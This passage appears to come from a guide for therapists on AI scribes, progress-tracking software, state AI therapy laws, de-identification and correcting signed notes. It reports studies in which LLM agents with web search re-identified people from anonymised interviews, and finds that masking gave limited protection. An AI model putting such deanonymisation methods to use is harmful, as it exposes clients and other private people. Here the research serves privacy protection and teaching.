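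A flag that is right one time in three is still useful, because a flagged client is four times as likely as the average client to be getting worse, and checking the flag may take only a few minutes.

### Therapists are poor at predicting deterioration

Without a flag, therapists seem to notice very few of the clients who are getting worse. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-IV feedback* describes a study in which Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict the outcomes of 550 clients. The therapists expected three to get worse, but 40 did, so they missed at least 37.

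The therapists may have noticed that a client would deteriorate but been reluctant to write it down. However, *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* reports that Lambert and colleagues found that therapists were less likely than their own patients to recognise that treatment was failing.

Therapists' judgement appears less accurate than a routine outcome questionnaire at predicting which patients will deteriorate, according to the paper on borderline personality disorder feedback.

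Therapists can't tell from their own caseloads whether clients do better when their therapists see the scores. If this feedback lowered final PHQ-9 scores by one point on average, no therapist would see the benefit in any one client, because one point is well within the error of a single score. The benefit would still be worth having across a service with thousands of clients, since the questionnaire takes a few minutes. But a benefit from questionnaire feedback wouldn't prove that software inferring a client's condition from notes also helps.

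### Wrong flags accepted, correct flags dismissed

Earlier experiments with AI advice mostly found that clinicians accepted too much of it. But a therapist can also do harm by rejecting a correct flag. In the worked example, a therapist who dismissed every flag would be right about two times in three and would feel vindicated most weeks. Among 1,000 clients, however, that therapist would dismiss the flags for 64 people who were getting worse.

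The study of feedback in borderline personality disorder treatment lists several understandable reasons for continuing a treatment that isn't working. Patients may feel supported by the therapist, and therapists may not want to disappoint them or admit that the therapy is bringing too little change. A therapist in this position can conveniently ignore a flag from a program known to be wrong most of the time.

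Accepting a wrong flag can also do harm, because the therapist might abandon an approach that was working slowly or alarm a client who had felt reasonably hopeful.

The sensible response to a flag is to find out more before deciding either way. K.'s therapist might do it like this, if the program flagged her:

1. Open the scores and look for a missing week, a form the client filled in twice, or an item misread.
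2. Compare the change with the threshold for reliable change, using the first score and more than one recent one.
3. Read the separate answers, especially the ninth.
4. Ask the client how things have been going, and whether the therapy is helping.
5. Write down the decision, the reason for it and a date to look again.

*Why do patients go off track?* found that suicidality, low motivation for therapy and recent life events predicted which patients would go off track, so these are worth asking about in step four. The quality of the relationship with the therapist, social support and emotion regulation did not predict it. The relationship is still worth discussing, since one study can't rule it out, but a therapist who asks only "Are we getting on all right?" may miss a redundancy or a bereavement.

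Step five matters because it is hard to tell at the time whether dismissing a flag is right. A note such as "Flag probably due to her father's funeral; repeat PHQ-9 in two weeks" commits the therapist to checking. If the therapist only clicks "dismiss", there is no recorded explanation to check later.

The absence of a flag also warrants some scepticism. In the example, 16 of the 798 unflagged clients (2%) were getting worse. That rate is low, but it counts only worsening that the questionnaire can detect. *Deterioration in mental health* discusses experiences that can be part of getting worse, including increased self-harm and a loss of motivation or hope. A client may report sleeping and eating better while losing hope that therapy could help.

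The total can also hide a change in a single answer. K.'s score could fall from 11 to 10 in a week when her ninth answer, about thoughts of death or self-harm, rose from "not at all" to "several days", if two other answers each improved by a point. Under the questionnaire's diagnostic rules, these thoughts count if they are present at all, whereas the other symptoms must occur on more than half the days. A progress chart should show the ninth item on its own line.

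### Symptoms and themes from text

Programs that read transcripts can track things that forms don't cover, such as how often K. blames herself for the separation. They can also be wrong in more ways than a chart of her own sleep ratings, because a language model has to interpret what she meant by "better".

Recent tests are promising for a narrower task, scoring how skilfully therapists apply a method. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change, and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Sixteen people scored ten sessions of each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with their average was 0.959 for motivational interviewing and 0.934 for CBT.

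Agreeing with an average is easier than agreeing with one person, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. The researchers therefore also compared each human rater with the average of the other fifteen, and the median results were 0.944 and 0.877. By that comparison, the model did at least as well as a typical rater.

However, thirteen of the sixteen raters came from an online recruitment site that required only English as a first language, and only three were physicians with experience of these therapies. The main tests used ten-exchange conversations between two AI models, one of them instructed to act as a novice, intermediate or expert therapist. Telling these three skill levels apart is probably much easier than judging a weak session by a competent therapist.

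The same researchers tested the model on 133 real counselling transcripts labelled as high or low quality. It classified 91.7% correctly, but 110 of the transcripts were labelled high quality, so a program that rated every transcript high would have scored 83%. The published figures imply that the model correctly identified 18 of the 23 low-quality transcripts.

All of this concerns the therapist's skill, and a model that can recognise a good reflective question may still misjudge how depressed the client is. The closest evidence on client symptoms is the small Berlin comparison of psychiatric interviews, in which an older model did much worse than the human interviewer. A current model may well do better, but a therapist would need to see it tested on real sessions against an independent measure, such as a clinician's structured interview.

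Inferred trends can also mislead because clients don't mention every problem every week, and a better model won't necessarily fix this. If K. spends session eight talking about her sister and doesn't mention sleep, a program that counts complaints will show her insomnia disappearing. The reviewer should be able to tell "client said she slept well" from "nobody mentioned sleep", which requires opening the passages behind the trend and a list of the sessions that contributed none.

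### Errors in notes become trends

Many programs analyze the signed notes rather than the transcript, which the vendor may have deleted, so any error missed in review becomes part of the data. A rough estimate from general medicine is that 21 in every 100 signed notes still contain an error. If that rate applies to therapy notes and errors occur independently, a series of eight notes would be error-free only 15% of the time. Most of those errors would involve information the trend doesn't use, but the therapist can't know in advance which ones.

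Scribes' errors often lean one way, so they don't cancel out over many sessions as random errors partly would. If a scribe tends to turn hedged answers like "Sunday, a bit" into "denies suicidal ideation", more sessions won't correct the trend. For example, a client might speak openly about suicidal thoughts for a month and then grow guarded. The first four notes would record the thoughts and the next four would record denials, so the program would show the risk as resolved just when the client has become harder to read.

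An AI scribe that reuses the previous note can repeat its mistakes, and a repeated mistake looks like a stable finding. A software update can also create a false trend. If the new version writes "anxious" where the old one wrote "worried", anxiety will seem to rise in every client on the same date. A therapist who sees several clients change in the same week should check for a software update before looking for a cause in the clients.

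Checking such a trend against the notes is circular, because the trend came from those notes. K.'s therapist could open all seven, find "Denies suicidal ideation" in the last one and conclude that the program was right. The check has to use something the scribe didn't write: the client's own questionnaire answers, the transcript if it still exists, the key facts the therapist jotted down before opening each draft, or a direct question to the client. When the therapist corrects an old note, the program also has to recalculate the trend, or the error will remain in the chart.

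It would help if software kept the two kinds of evidence separate. A therapist can check both "PHQ-9 down 8 points since first session" and "suicidal ideation denied in 1 note, not mentioned in 3." The smooth sentence K.'s program wrote doesn't show which half rests on which kind of evidence.

### Illinois and the detection of "mental states"

In Illinois, a therapist may have to switch some of these features off, because the Illinois General Assembly barred licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The same Act permits AI-generated treatment plans that the professional has reviewed and approved, but the ban on detection has no such exception. If a feature falls under that ban, reviewing its output doesn't make it lawful.

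The Act doesn't define "detect" or "mental states", and depression is a mental state in the ordinary sense of the words. But the Act also lets AI analyse anonymised data "to track client progress or identify trends", subject to review. Progress in psychotherapy consists mostly of changes in mental states, so a ban on every statement about them would prohibit nearly all of this analysis. The ban must therefore cover some of these statements and not others, and the three products probably differ in how likely they are to fall under it.

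Charts of questionnaire scores seem safest, because the client reports her own state and the software only adds up nine numbers. Simple addition may not count as AI under the Act, which uses a definition from the state's Human Rights Act that requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

It is less certain that flags are allowed. A message that K.'s score is six points above the expected course describes a trend in data. "Client is deteriorating" comes closer to naming her mental state, although both messages might come from the same calculation. A cautious vendor would use the first wording. A court might not care about the wording if the program's purpose is to find people who are getting worse, but the therapist would have a good argument that the flag falls under the permission to identify trends.

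Inferring symptoms from transcripts carries the most risk. If a program reads K.'s words and reports rising hopelessness, it is hard to argue that it isn't detecting a mental state, and harder still if it judges distress from her tone of voice. Counting the sessions that mentioned her sister carries less risk because it describes what K. talked about.

The ban could apply to an ordinary progress note, such as K.'s first draft, which called her "engaged". A scribe arguably detects something when it goes beyond recording a statement such as "I feel sad" and adds its own conclusion that a client is engaged or that her depression is improving. Reading the Act that strictly would make many scribes unlawful in Illinois, which legislators probably didn't intend, since they expressly allowed AI to prepare therapy notes. A therapist there can avoid the question by writing the Assessment paragraph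 personally.

Colorado's law also allows AI to analyse data to track a client's progress, and the National Law Review's summary lists no ban on detecting emotions or mental states. A therapist licensed in Colorado and Illinois could use an inferred-mood feature for a client in Denver, after reviewing its output, but would be wise to turn it off for a client in Chicago.

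## Whether anonymised client data is anonymous

A chart of K.'s PHQ-9 scores probably doesn't count as detecting her mental state, but in Illinois the data must also be anonymised. State law permits AI to analyse "anonymized data to track client progress or identify trends" but doesn't define "anonymized", which normally describes data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. To track K.'s progress, however, the software has to link the 18 from session one and the 10 from session seven to the same client, and her therapist has to know that this client is K.

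The condition also fits awkwardly with the permission to draft notes, which doesn't mention anonymity. An AI scribe may listen to K. for fifty minutes and write a note under her full name, but it may chart her scores only if they are anonymised.

As introduced, Colorado's HB 26-1195 also limited this analysis to "anonymized data". The act that the governor signed omits the word "anonymized", as does the National Law Review's summary of it. A Colorado therapist can therefore analyse scores under a client's name, as long as the use complies with HIPAA and other privacy laws.

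### Pseudonymised, de-identified, anonymised

| Term | Meaning | K.'s scores in that form | Who can still link them to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudonymised | A code replaces the name, and someone can still link it back | "Client 7F2Q: 18, 17, 17, 14, 13, 11, 10" | Whoever holds the list of codes |
| De-identified | The data meets the US health privacy rule's test for removal of identity | The same line, if it passes the test | The therapist, who may keep the list |
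| Anonymised | Nobody can reasonably link the data to a person any longer; laws differ on the test | "Average fall among 400 clients: 5 points" | In theory, nobody |

A record can be both pseudonymised and de-identified, because HIPAA lets a provider keep a code for matching de-identified records to people. The provider must not derive the code from information about the client or disclose how to reverse it. A random code would therefore be allowed, but not one like "K85", made from a client's initial and birth year.

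This suggests a workable reading of the Illinois Act, in which "anonymized" means de-identified for whoever runs the software, while the therapist keeps the key. Legislators may well have wanted to keep names from software companies, since another section of the Act makes client records confidential. A court could instead apply the ordinary meaning of the word. The permission would then cover trends across a large group of clients, but the phrase "track client progress" would have almost no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect.

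### The two American tests

The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two ways to meet the HIPAA standard. One, the Safe Harbor method, requires the provider to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, small geographic areas and every part of a date except the year. The provider must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

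Without dates, K.'s chart would show sessions one to seven evenly spaced, which would hide a three-week gap after a bad Sunday. The therapist can probably avoid this by sending the number of days since the first session instead of dates.

The other method is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. According to Mondaq, the expert doesn't need a particular degree or certification. *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, a page by the consultant John D. Cook, ties the risk to what the expected recipient could do with other reasonably available information. So the same table might pass if it goes to a researcher in another state but fail if it goes to K.'s employer.

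Once data passes either test, HIPAA no longer regulates it, although *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) notes that other legal, ethical or institutional limits may still apply. It therefore matters whether the tests work for therapy records. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that Safe Harbor suits older tabular data better than clinical notes. K.'s draft supports their argument, because it contains no name, address or telephone number and would pass through Safe Harbor almost unchanged, yet her sister would recognise it at once.

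Software can also miss identifiers that are on the list. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which a model trained on a different set of medical notes found only 39% of the names, while tools that looked words up in dictionaries found 97%. A therapist whose vendor promises automatic de-identification should ask whether anyone has tested it on therapy notes.

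### The European test and the case of the failed bank

European law uses a general test rather than a list of identifiers. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If a therapist holds the key to K.'s code, the coded scores are still K.'s personal data in the therapist's hands. It was less clear whether they are also personal data for a software company that has the scores but not the key.

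The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered that question in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that random codes replaced the names, and only the SRB could link the codes back to the names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

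The judges decided three points in the case, known as EDPS v SRB, and each one matters for therapy:

- A person's opinions are data about that person, because they express the person's thinking. Almost everything K. says in a session would qualify.
- Coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone. If the code effectively prevents the recipient from identifying anyone, the recipient may not be handling personal data at all.
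- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it. A therapist in Dublin would have to tell clients about the vendor even if the vendor couldn't identify any of them.

The ruling concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation. The judges sent the case back to a lower court without settling the dispute. Whether a vendor holds personal data still depends on the facts. A vendor that receives only "7F2Q" and seven scores has a good argument that it does not, but not if it also stores the client's transcripts or billing details.

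### Psychotherapy notes and substance-use records

American providers need a client's written authorisation to use or disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions such as the therapist's own use in treating the client. If AI transcripts counted as psychotherapy notes, a vendor would find it much harder to reuse them.

It is unsettled whether session transcripts count as psychotherapy notes. A transcript documents the conversation in a counselling session, the definition covers notes in any medium, and an AI scribe often stores the transcript apart from the chart. However, the definition describes notes recorded by a mental health professional, and here software does the recording. A full transcript also includes material the definition excludes, such as K.'s answer about her medication. Keeping the transcript out of the chart preserves the argument for protection, but a therapist shouldn't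 promise clients that the argument will succeed.

Signed progress notes and questionnaire scores fall outside the definition, and most trend analysis uses exactly those two things.

Separate federal rules protect records that identify someone as a patient of a federally assisted substance-use treatment programme. Many programmes count as federally assisted because they take part in Medicare or are tax-exempt. Using these records against the patient in court generally requires the patient's consent or a court order. Since a 2024 revision, a patient can give one consent covering all future uses for treatment, payment and operations, but counselling notes that the programme keeps separately require a separate consent. The rules would cover an AI transcript made in such a programme, with the same doubt about whether it counts as separate counselling notes. They probably don't apply to K.'s therapist,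 because asking a client about drinking doesn't make a general practice a substance-use programme.

### Forty clients in forty cells

Suppose a therapist with 40 clients removes all names and reports results by four age bands, two sexes and five diagnoses.

**4 × 2 × 5 = 40 cells, so 40 clients ÷ 40 cells = 1 client per cell on average**

If clients fell into the cells at random, the chance that none of the other 39 shared K.'s cell would be (39/40)^39, or 37%. About 15 of the 40 clients would be alone in their cells. If K. were one of them, someone who knew that she was a client, and her age, sex and diagnosis, could read her score from the table.

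Real caseloads are less evenly spread. Several women around forty with depression might be hard to tell apart, while the only man over sixty with obsessive-compulsive disorder stands out. Extra details quickly increase the number of clients who stand out. Adding whether the client is separated would double the number of cells, and if half the clients were separated, about 24 of the 40 would be alone in their cell.

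The therapist could drop diagnosis from the table. The remaining eight cells would hold five clients each on average, with almost nobody alone in a cell, but the table could no longer show whether clients with depression were improving. A service with 4,000 clients could keep diagnosis, because each of the original 40 cells would hold about 100 people.

K.'s scores can identify her even without her age or diagnosis. Each PHQ-9 total has 28 possible values, so seven in a row can form about 13.5 billion sequences. Real sequences cluster, but another of the 40 clients is very unlikely to have scored exactly 18, 17, 17, 14, 13, 11 and 10. An insurer that has K.'s scores under her name could match them to the "anonymous" line.

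Averages can also reveal a single client's score. Suppose one report gives an average score of 12.0 for ten clients, and the next gives 12.2 for the same scores with K.'s removed. The totals are 120 and about 110, so K. scored 10.

### Experiments on identifying people from what they say

Free text contains far more detail than a table, and language models have made it easier to use. Three papers from 2026 tested this on interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had published in December 2025. The company had interviewed 1,250 professionals about using AI at work and removed identifying details.

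Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to try to deanonymise 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned specific research. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports a test on a similar set of 33 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, then covered all 1,250 interviews.

Nobody outside the company can be certain who the interviewees were, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They used 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had other web pages about them. A model wrote a fictional interview for each person using facts from those pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers.

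| Test | Interviews | Identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 24 with scientists | 6 linked to specific published work (25%) |
| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 33 with scientists | 11 claimed, 2 of them doubtful; 9 remain (27%) |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | 1,250 with professionals | 43 after checking (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li, invented interviews | 822 based on real people | 47% to 48% for each of the five best set-ups |

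The rate falls from about 25% to 3.4% largely because the first two tests used scientists who had described their research, which is easy to match with a published paper. Most people in most jobs have no similar public record of their work.

Masking named people, places and organisations gave limited protection in the 822 invented interviews. In a sample of interviews that the models had already solved, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people after masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the average accuracy. Wen and Li also found that confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in six of the set-ups, where high-confidence guesses were right 89% to 97% of the time. A 3.4% success rate is therefore more troubling than it sounds, because an attacker may not have to check hundreds of wrong names to find the right ones.

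None of these findings show how often therapy clients could be identified. The 822 people had posted information about themselves online, and the interviews were about their work. No web page describes K.'s sleep, so a stranger with her transcript might fail to identify her. A novelist, a local politician or someone whose divorce was reported in the newspapers would be much easier to identify.

K. is more likely to be identified by someone who already knows her. Her husband, from whom she is separating, could recognise her from the Sunday visit, the sister and the sleepless nights without AI or a search engine. Someone like him might also have a stronger motive than a stranger.

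### When the story itself identifies the client

Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, studied this problem with 90 psychiatric case histories from a published teaching collection. They compared the usual masking of identifiers with two methods that used a language model to rewrite each history. One rewrote it directly. The other, their own program, turned the history into a diagram of symptoms, treatments and events in chronological order, changed the personal details in the diagram, and wrote a new history from it.

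Masking removed the names from the histories but left nearly all of the story. Masked histories scored 0.90 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.80 for plain rewrites and 0.72 for the program's versions.

Five psychiatrists then read ten original histories and rated, from 1 to 5, how recognisable two new versions of each were. A more careful rewrite without the diagram averaged 2.8, and the program's version averaged 1.5. The psychiatrists had just read the originals, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for someone who knows the client. But the ratings are only impressions, nobody tried to identify a real patient, and textbook cases are tidier than a therapist's notes.

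Even the program's versions were not always safe. Two psychiatrists gave one history a 3 because it involved Lyme disease, which is so unusual in psychiatry that clinicians would remember the case. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which used psychiatric hospital records to test AI models, avoided this problem by leaving out rare and violence-related cases. The hospital also gave the researchers no key linking the records to patients. This approach is much closer to real anonymisation and suits research, but a therapist can't leave out a client because her history is memorable.

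### Voices and other people

A voice can identify someone even if nothing they say does. Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers include "voice prints", and anyone with a clear recording can make one, so it would be hard to justify calling session audio de-identified. Elsayed adds that background sounds increase the risk. A railway station announcement or a child calling K. by name would stay on the recording even after someone had removed identifying details from the transcript. Deleting the audio removes this risk but makes the note somewhat harder to check later.

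Clients also name other people. Safe Harbor requires the provider to remove the identifiers of a client's relatives, employers and household members, so the provider must remove the name of K.'s sister. The list doesn't mention friends, such as the one K. plans to ring on Sundays. If K. used that friend's full name, a program that followed the list literally could leave it in, although someone might use it to identify K.

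The record still describes the sister's drinking after her name is removed. In Europe, that description could be sensitive data about her as well as K., and she has had no chance to object. The Illinois consent rule covers only the client. Couples' records are even harder to anonymise, because each partner knows most of the other's story. Lim and Kim left a couples therapy case out of their study because their method assumes one patient per record.

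### What the client has agreed to

Illinois requires a client's written consent before AI assists with records or analysis "where the client's therapeutic session is recorded or transcribed". The therapist must explain in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client can withdraw consent, and accepting general terms of use that mention AI doesn't count. The rule doesn't apply if the session wasn't recorded or transcribed, so it wouldn't require a therapist to ask clients before giving software five years of typed notes and PHQ-9 scores to analyse.

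Colorado's rule is narrower in one respect. It requires written consent before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session, so it doesn't clearly cover AI analysis of a transcript that a person typed.

| Use of AI | Consent in Illinois | Consent in Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording a session and drafting the note | Yes | Yes |
| Analysing a transcript that a person typed | Yes | Apparently not |
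| Analysing typed notes of unrecorded sessions | No | No |
| Charting questionnaire scores, with no recording | No | No |

Colorado's rule is clearer about later changes. One consent covers all future sessions unless the purpose or manner of use "materially changes". If K. lived in Denver and had agreed to a scribe for writing notes, her therapist would struggle to argue that a new feature tracking her self-blame across sessions served the same purpose. Illinois's requirement that consent be "specific" supports the same conclusion. Colorado's law, unlike Illinois's, also bars therapists from refusing treatment to clients who decline AI recording.

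HIPAA generally lets providers use existing records for treatment and for running their practice without asking clients. Therapists have good reason to ask anyway. In a survey by the health research organisation KFF, cited by NPR, about 77% of Americans worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that people often sign consent forms without reading them or because they feel pressured, and that therapists should discuss any recording aloud. The same conversation could cover old notes in two sentences. It is better to have it before a client finds out another way, as a patient who sued Sharp HealthCare over an AI recording says he did.

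### When the vendor keeps a copy

Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles records for a therapist can de-identify them for its own purposes only if its contract with the therapist allows it. The vendor can then use the de-identified records to train AI models or pass them on, because HIPAA no longer applies to them. The permission may be one sentence in an agreement the therapist accepted online.

Tal Salman of Berries told NPR that the company doesn't use therapy content for training, while SimplePractice by default retains de-identified transcripts from new users to improve its product. Clients may know little about either policy. According to Elsayed, patients in many clinics are told only that a recording helps with documentation, not who can access it, how long it will be kept, or whether it will be used to train a model.

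Letting vendors train on real therapy sessions would probably help AI scribes, which make more mistakes with psychiatric symptoms than with simple facts. But it conflicts with consent that clients can withdraw. If K. changes her mind, the vendor can delete her transcript only if it can still tell which one is hers, which would mean the transcript was not fully anonymised. Undoing training that has already happened is even harder. Asking clients separately, with "no" as the default, would respect their choice better than a setting in the therapist's account.

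In Illinois, the therapist's full responsibility includes "data use". Colorado's bill contained the same phrase, but legislators dropped it from the final act. The act prohibits companies from advertising AI in a way that suggests users' data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality.

### What the reviewer loses

The Illinois clause that requires anonymised data also requires review by a licensed professional, and the more thoroughly the data is anonymised, the harder it is to review. A colleague who has only an anonymous line of data can't check it against the session record, or ask the client whether the program is right that she reported no suicidal thoughts.

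Rewriting records to hide clients' identities can also change the facts under review. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification with language models, treats the loss of clinical information as a separate problem to measure. Lim and Kim warn that free rewriting can turn delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur, or add something like a hallucination.

Their own program deliberately replaces test results with others in the same clinical range. This is sensible for a teaching case but would make a progress chart misleading. If a program did this to K.'s PHQ-9 scores, her first score of 18 could become anything from 15 to 19, and her last score of 10 anything from 10 to 14. Her reliable improvement of eight points might then appear as a one-point drop, from 15 to 14.

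A practice has three realistic ways to balance privacy and review.

| Arrangement | What leaves the practice | What the therapist can check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis inside the practice | Nothing | Scores, notes and any transcript | Text analysis needs powerful computers; named data may not be "anonymized" in Illinois |
| Aggregate reports | Totals and averages | The arithmetic, from the original scores | No information about K.; small groups reveal individuals |
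| Coded data, with the key held by the therapist | Scores and single answers under a random code | K.'s own result, once matched to her record | Fails if the vendor also holds her name |

Analysing data inside the practice gives the reviewer the most information, but analysing text this way takes a powerful computer. Lim and Kim ran their language model on a machine with four professional graphics cards, which few therapists own. Aggregate reports suit a large clinic that wants to know whether its clients improve on average, but they don't show which client a therapist should worry about.

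Coded scores are the best of the three for tracking individual clients with outside software. The therapist would send a random code, the days since the first session and the nine answers on each form, but not names, notes or transcripts. The ninth answer would still be visible, and when the program flagged 7F2Q, the therapist could match the code to K. and check the flag against the rest of her record. This would also fit the workable reading of "anonymized" in Illinois. A colleague doing the review instead would need access to the key or to K.'s therapist.

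The code achieves little if one company supplies both the scribe and the progress charts, because that company already has K.'s name and perhaps her transcripts. Removing her name from the chart would then hide her identity mainly from the reviewer. A therapist with forty clients can avoid this problem for questionnaire scores by charting them in a spreadsheet on the practice's own computer.

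## Who answers for an error after sign-off

If K.'s therapist signs the scribe's first draft unchanged, all six errors enter K.'s record under the therapist's name, and people who never used the scribe will act on them.

### Where a signed error goes next

An error in a signed note usually spreads first to the next note, if the scribe reuses the old one or the therapist copies text forward. Elsayed says such copying can carry errors into later treatment decisions, bills and legal documents.

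Referral letters draw on the same notes. If the therapist refers K. for a sleep assessment, the clinic may read that she drinks on Sundays and begin by looking into that.

An insurer receives a claim listing a diagnosis and session length, and can ask for the supporting note. The invented grounding exercise wouldn't change the fee, but in an audit it is a record of a service that nobody provided. A wrong session length is more serious because it can change the fee. The federal False Claims Act penalises knowingly false claims to programmes such as Medicare, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A therapist who signs every draft without reading it would have trouble arguing that a pattern of such errors was innocent.

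K.'s draft may do the most harm in a court file. She is separating from her husband, and if they had children and fought over custody, his lawyer might ask for her therapy records. Every American state protects what clients tell therapists, but with exceptions that some courts apply when a parent's mental health is in dispute. The lawyer could then quote "Reports drinking on Sunday with her sister" to K. as her own account.

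### What AI-written text does to later AI summaries

Software now reads records as well as writing them. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested what happens when the record already contains AI-written text. They had AI models write discharge summaries for 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an American archive of intensive-care records that predate AI scribes. Then they altered the records and ran the models again.

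The researchers first padded the record with AI-written summaries of earlier notes, until these made up between 5% and 50% of it. They padded other copies to the same length with boilerplate or text from the clinicians' own notes. Another AI model then scored the accuracy of the resulting accounts on a five-point scale. At 50%, the main model's accounts scored 0.47 points lower with AI summaries than with snippets of clinicians' text. That is about half the ordinary variation between attempts at the same account, so a reader of one record would never notice it. But the accounts from all seven models tested moved slightly further from the doctor's own. The effect vanished when the AI reworded clinicians' notes but kept their content, which suggests that the content of AI summaries causes it, not their style.

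The second alteration, which is closer to K.'s problem, added one unconfirmed diagnosis to a passage, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of its accounts when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, though the difference could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Overall quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the problem.

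A clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and considered only 14 of them unsupported by the record. Seven of the 14 had reappeared, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample deliberately included many repeated diagnoses, so seven in 14 doesn't estimate how often unsupported diagnoses reappear.

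As instructed, the models nearly always kept the hedge and called the diagnosis possible. K.'s note states its denial without a hedge, so even a faithful summary would repeat it. The results might also differ for therapy notes, because the experiment used intensive-care records, and it covered only one round of AI reading AI-written text.

### The healthy man with diabetes in his record

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes an error of this kind. A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He didn't have diabetes and assumed someone had made a clerical mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together.

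They found a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI", a tool from the company Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for medical practices. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left that out and instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes, and several drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as 456 Care Road, "Health City".

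Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that a medical summariser, an employee who condenses documents for the record, spotted the mistake during review and began correcting it. The summariser was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that Anima only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer. Anima didn't answer Nolan's questions.

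The official account seems to describe the last step correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the error, because the summariser had to correct a document that the software had got almost entirely wrong. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. A program could also have refused to file a letter from Health City, or asked the summariser to confirm which version to keep.

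The tool was registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, and Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of such tools before it enters the record. Summarisers in British practices are often administrative staff, so the review may not have met that condition even if the right version had been saved. The label did help the nurse and the patient find out within minutes where the false diagnosis came from, whereas K.'s signed note carries only her therapist's name.

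### Correcting a signed note

A therapist who discovers an error doesn't have to wait for a complaint. Record systems normally lock a signed note, so the usual correction is a dated addendum that leaves the original readable. Overwriting the original could look like tampering if a dispute followed. K.'s therapist might write:

> **Addendum to session 7, written one week later:** The note wrongly states "Denies suicidal ideation". When I asked whether last month's thoughts had returned, the client said, "Not like before. Sunday, a bit. I wouldn't do anything." I made this correction from my jottings on the day of the session.

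The addendum corrects only one note. The therapist still has to look for the incorrect sentence in later notes, tell anyone who received it in a referral, and have the software recalculate any trend that used it. Otherwise, a program that reads the original note but skips the addendum will repeat the error.

Under HIPAA, a client like K. can also ask her therapist to amend the record. The therapist has 60 days to respond, with one possible extension of 30 days, and can refuse if the record is accurate and complete. K. can then submit a statement of disagreement, which must accompany any future disclosure of the disputed passage. If the therapist accepts, they must make reasonable efforts to inform the people K. names and anyone else they know has the error and might rely on it to her harm. The right to request an amendment doesn't cover psychotherapy notes kept separately from the rest of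 the record. Therapists who never bill electronically may fall outside HIPAA, in which case state law governs.

In Europe, the GDPR gives people the right to have false data corrected, normally within a month, and incomplete data completed. The right to completion matters when a note leaves out words such as "I wouldn't do anything". The therapist must also tell everyone who received the data about the change, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

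A client who disputes a note may not be able to get the recording that would settle the matter. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington judge has ruled that patients have no right to exam-room recordings, in one of the first such decisions in the country. The judge treated the audio as administrative material, like handwritten notes. But a recording also contains the client's side of the conversation, whereas handwritten notes contain only the clinician's version. Judges elsewhere may decide differently.

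### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

A lawsuit in San Diego centres on an allegedly false statement about consent in a patient's medical notes. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the allegations. Sharp, a large health system, began using Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at one of its clinics that July and learned that the clinic had recorded it only when he read his notes. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither happened.

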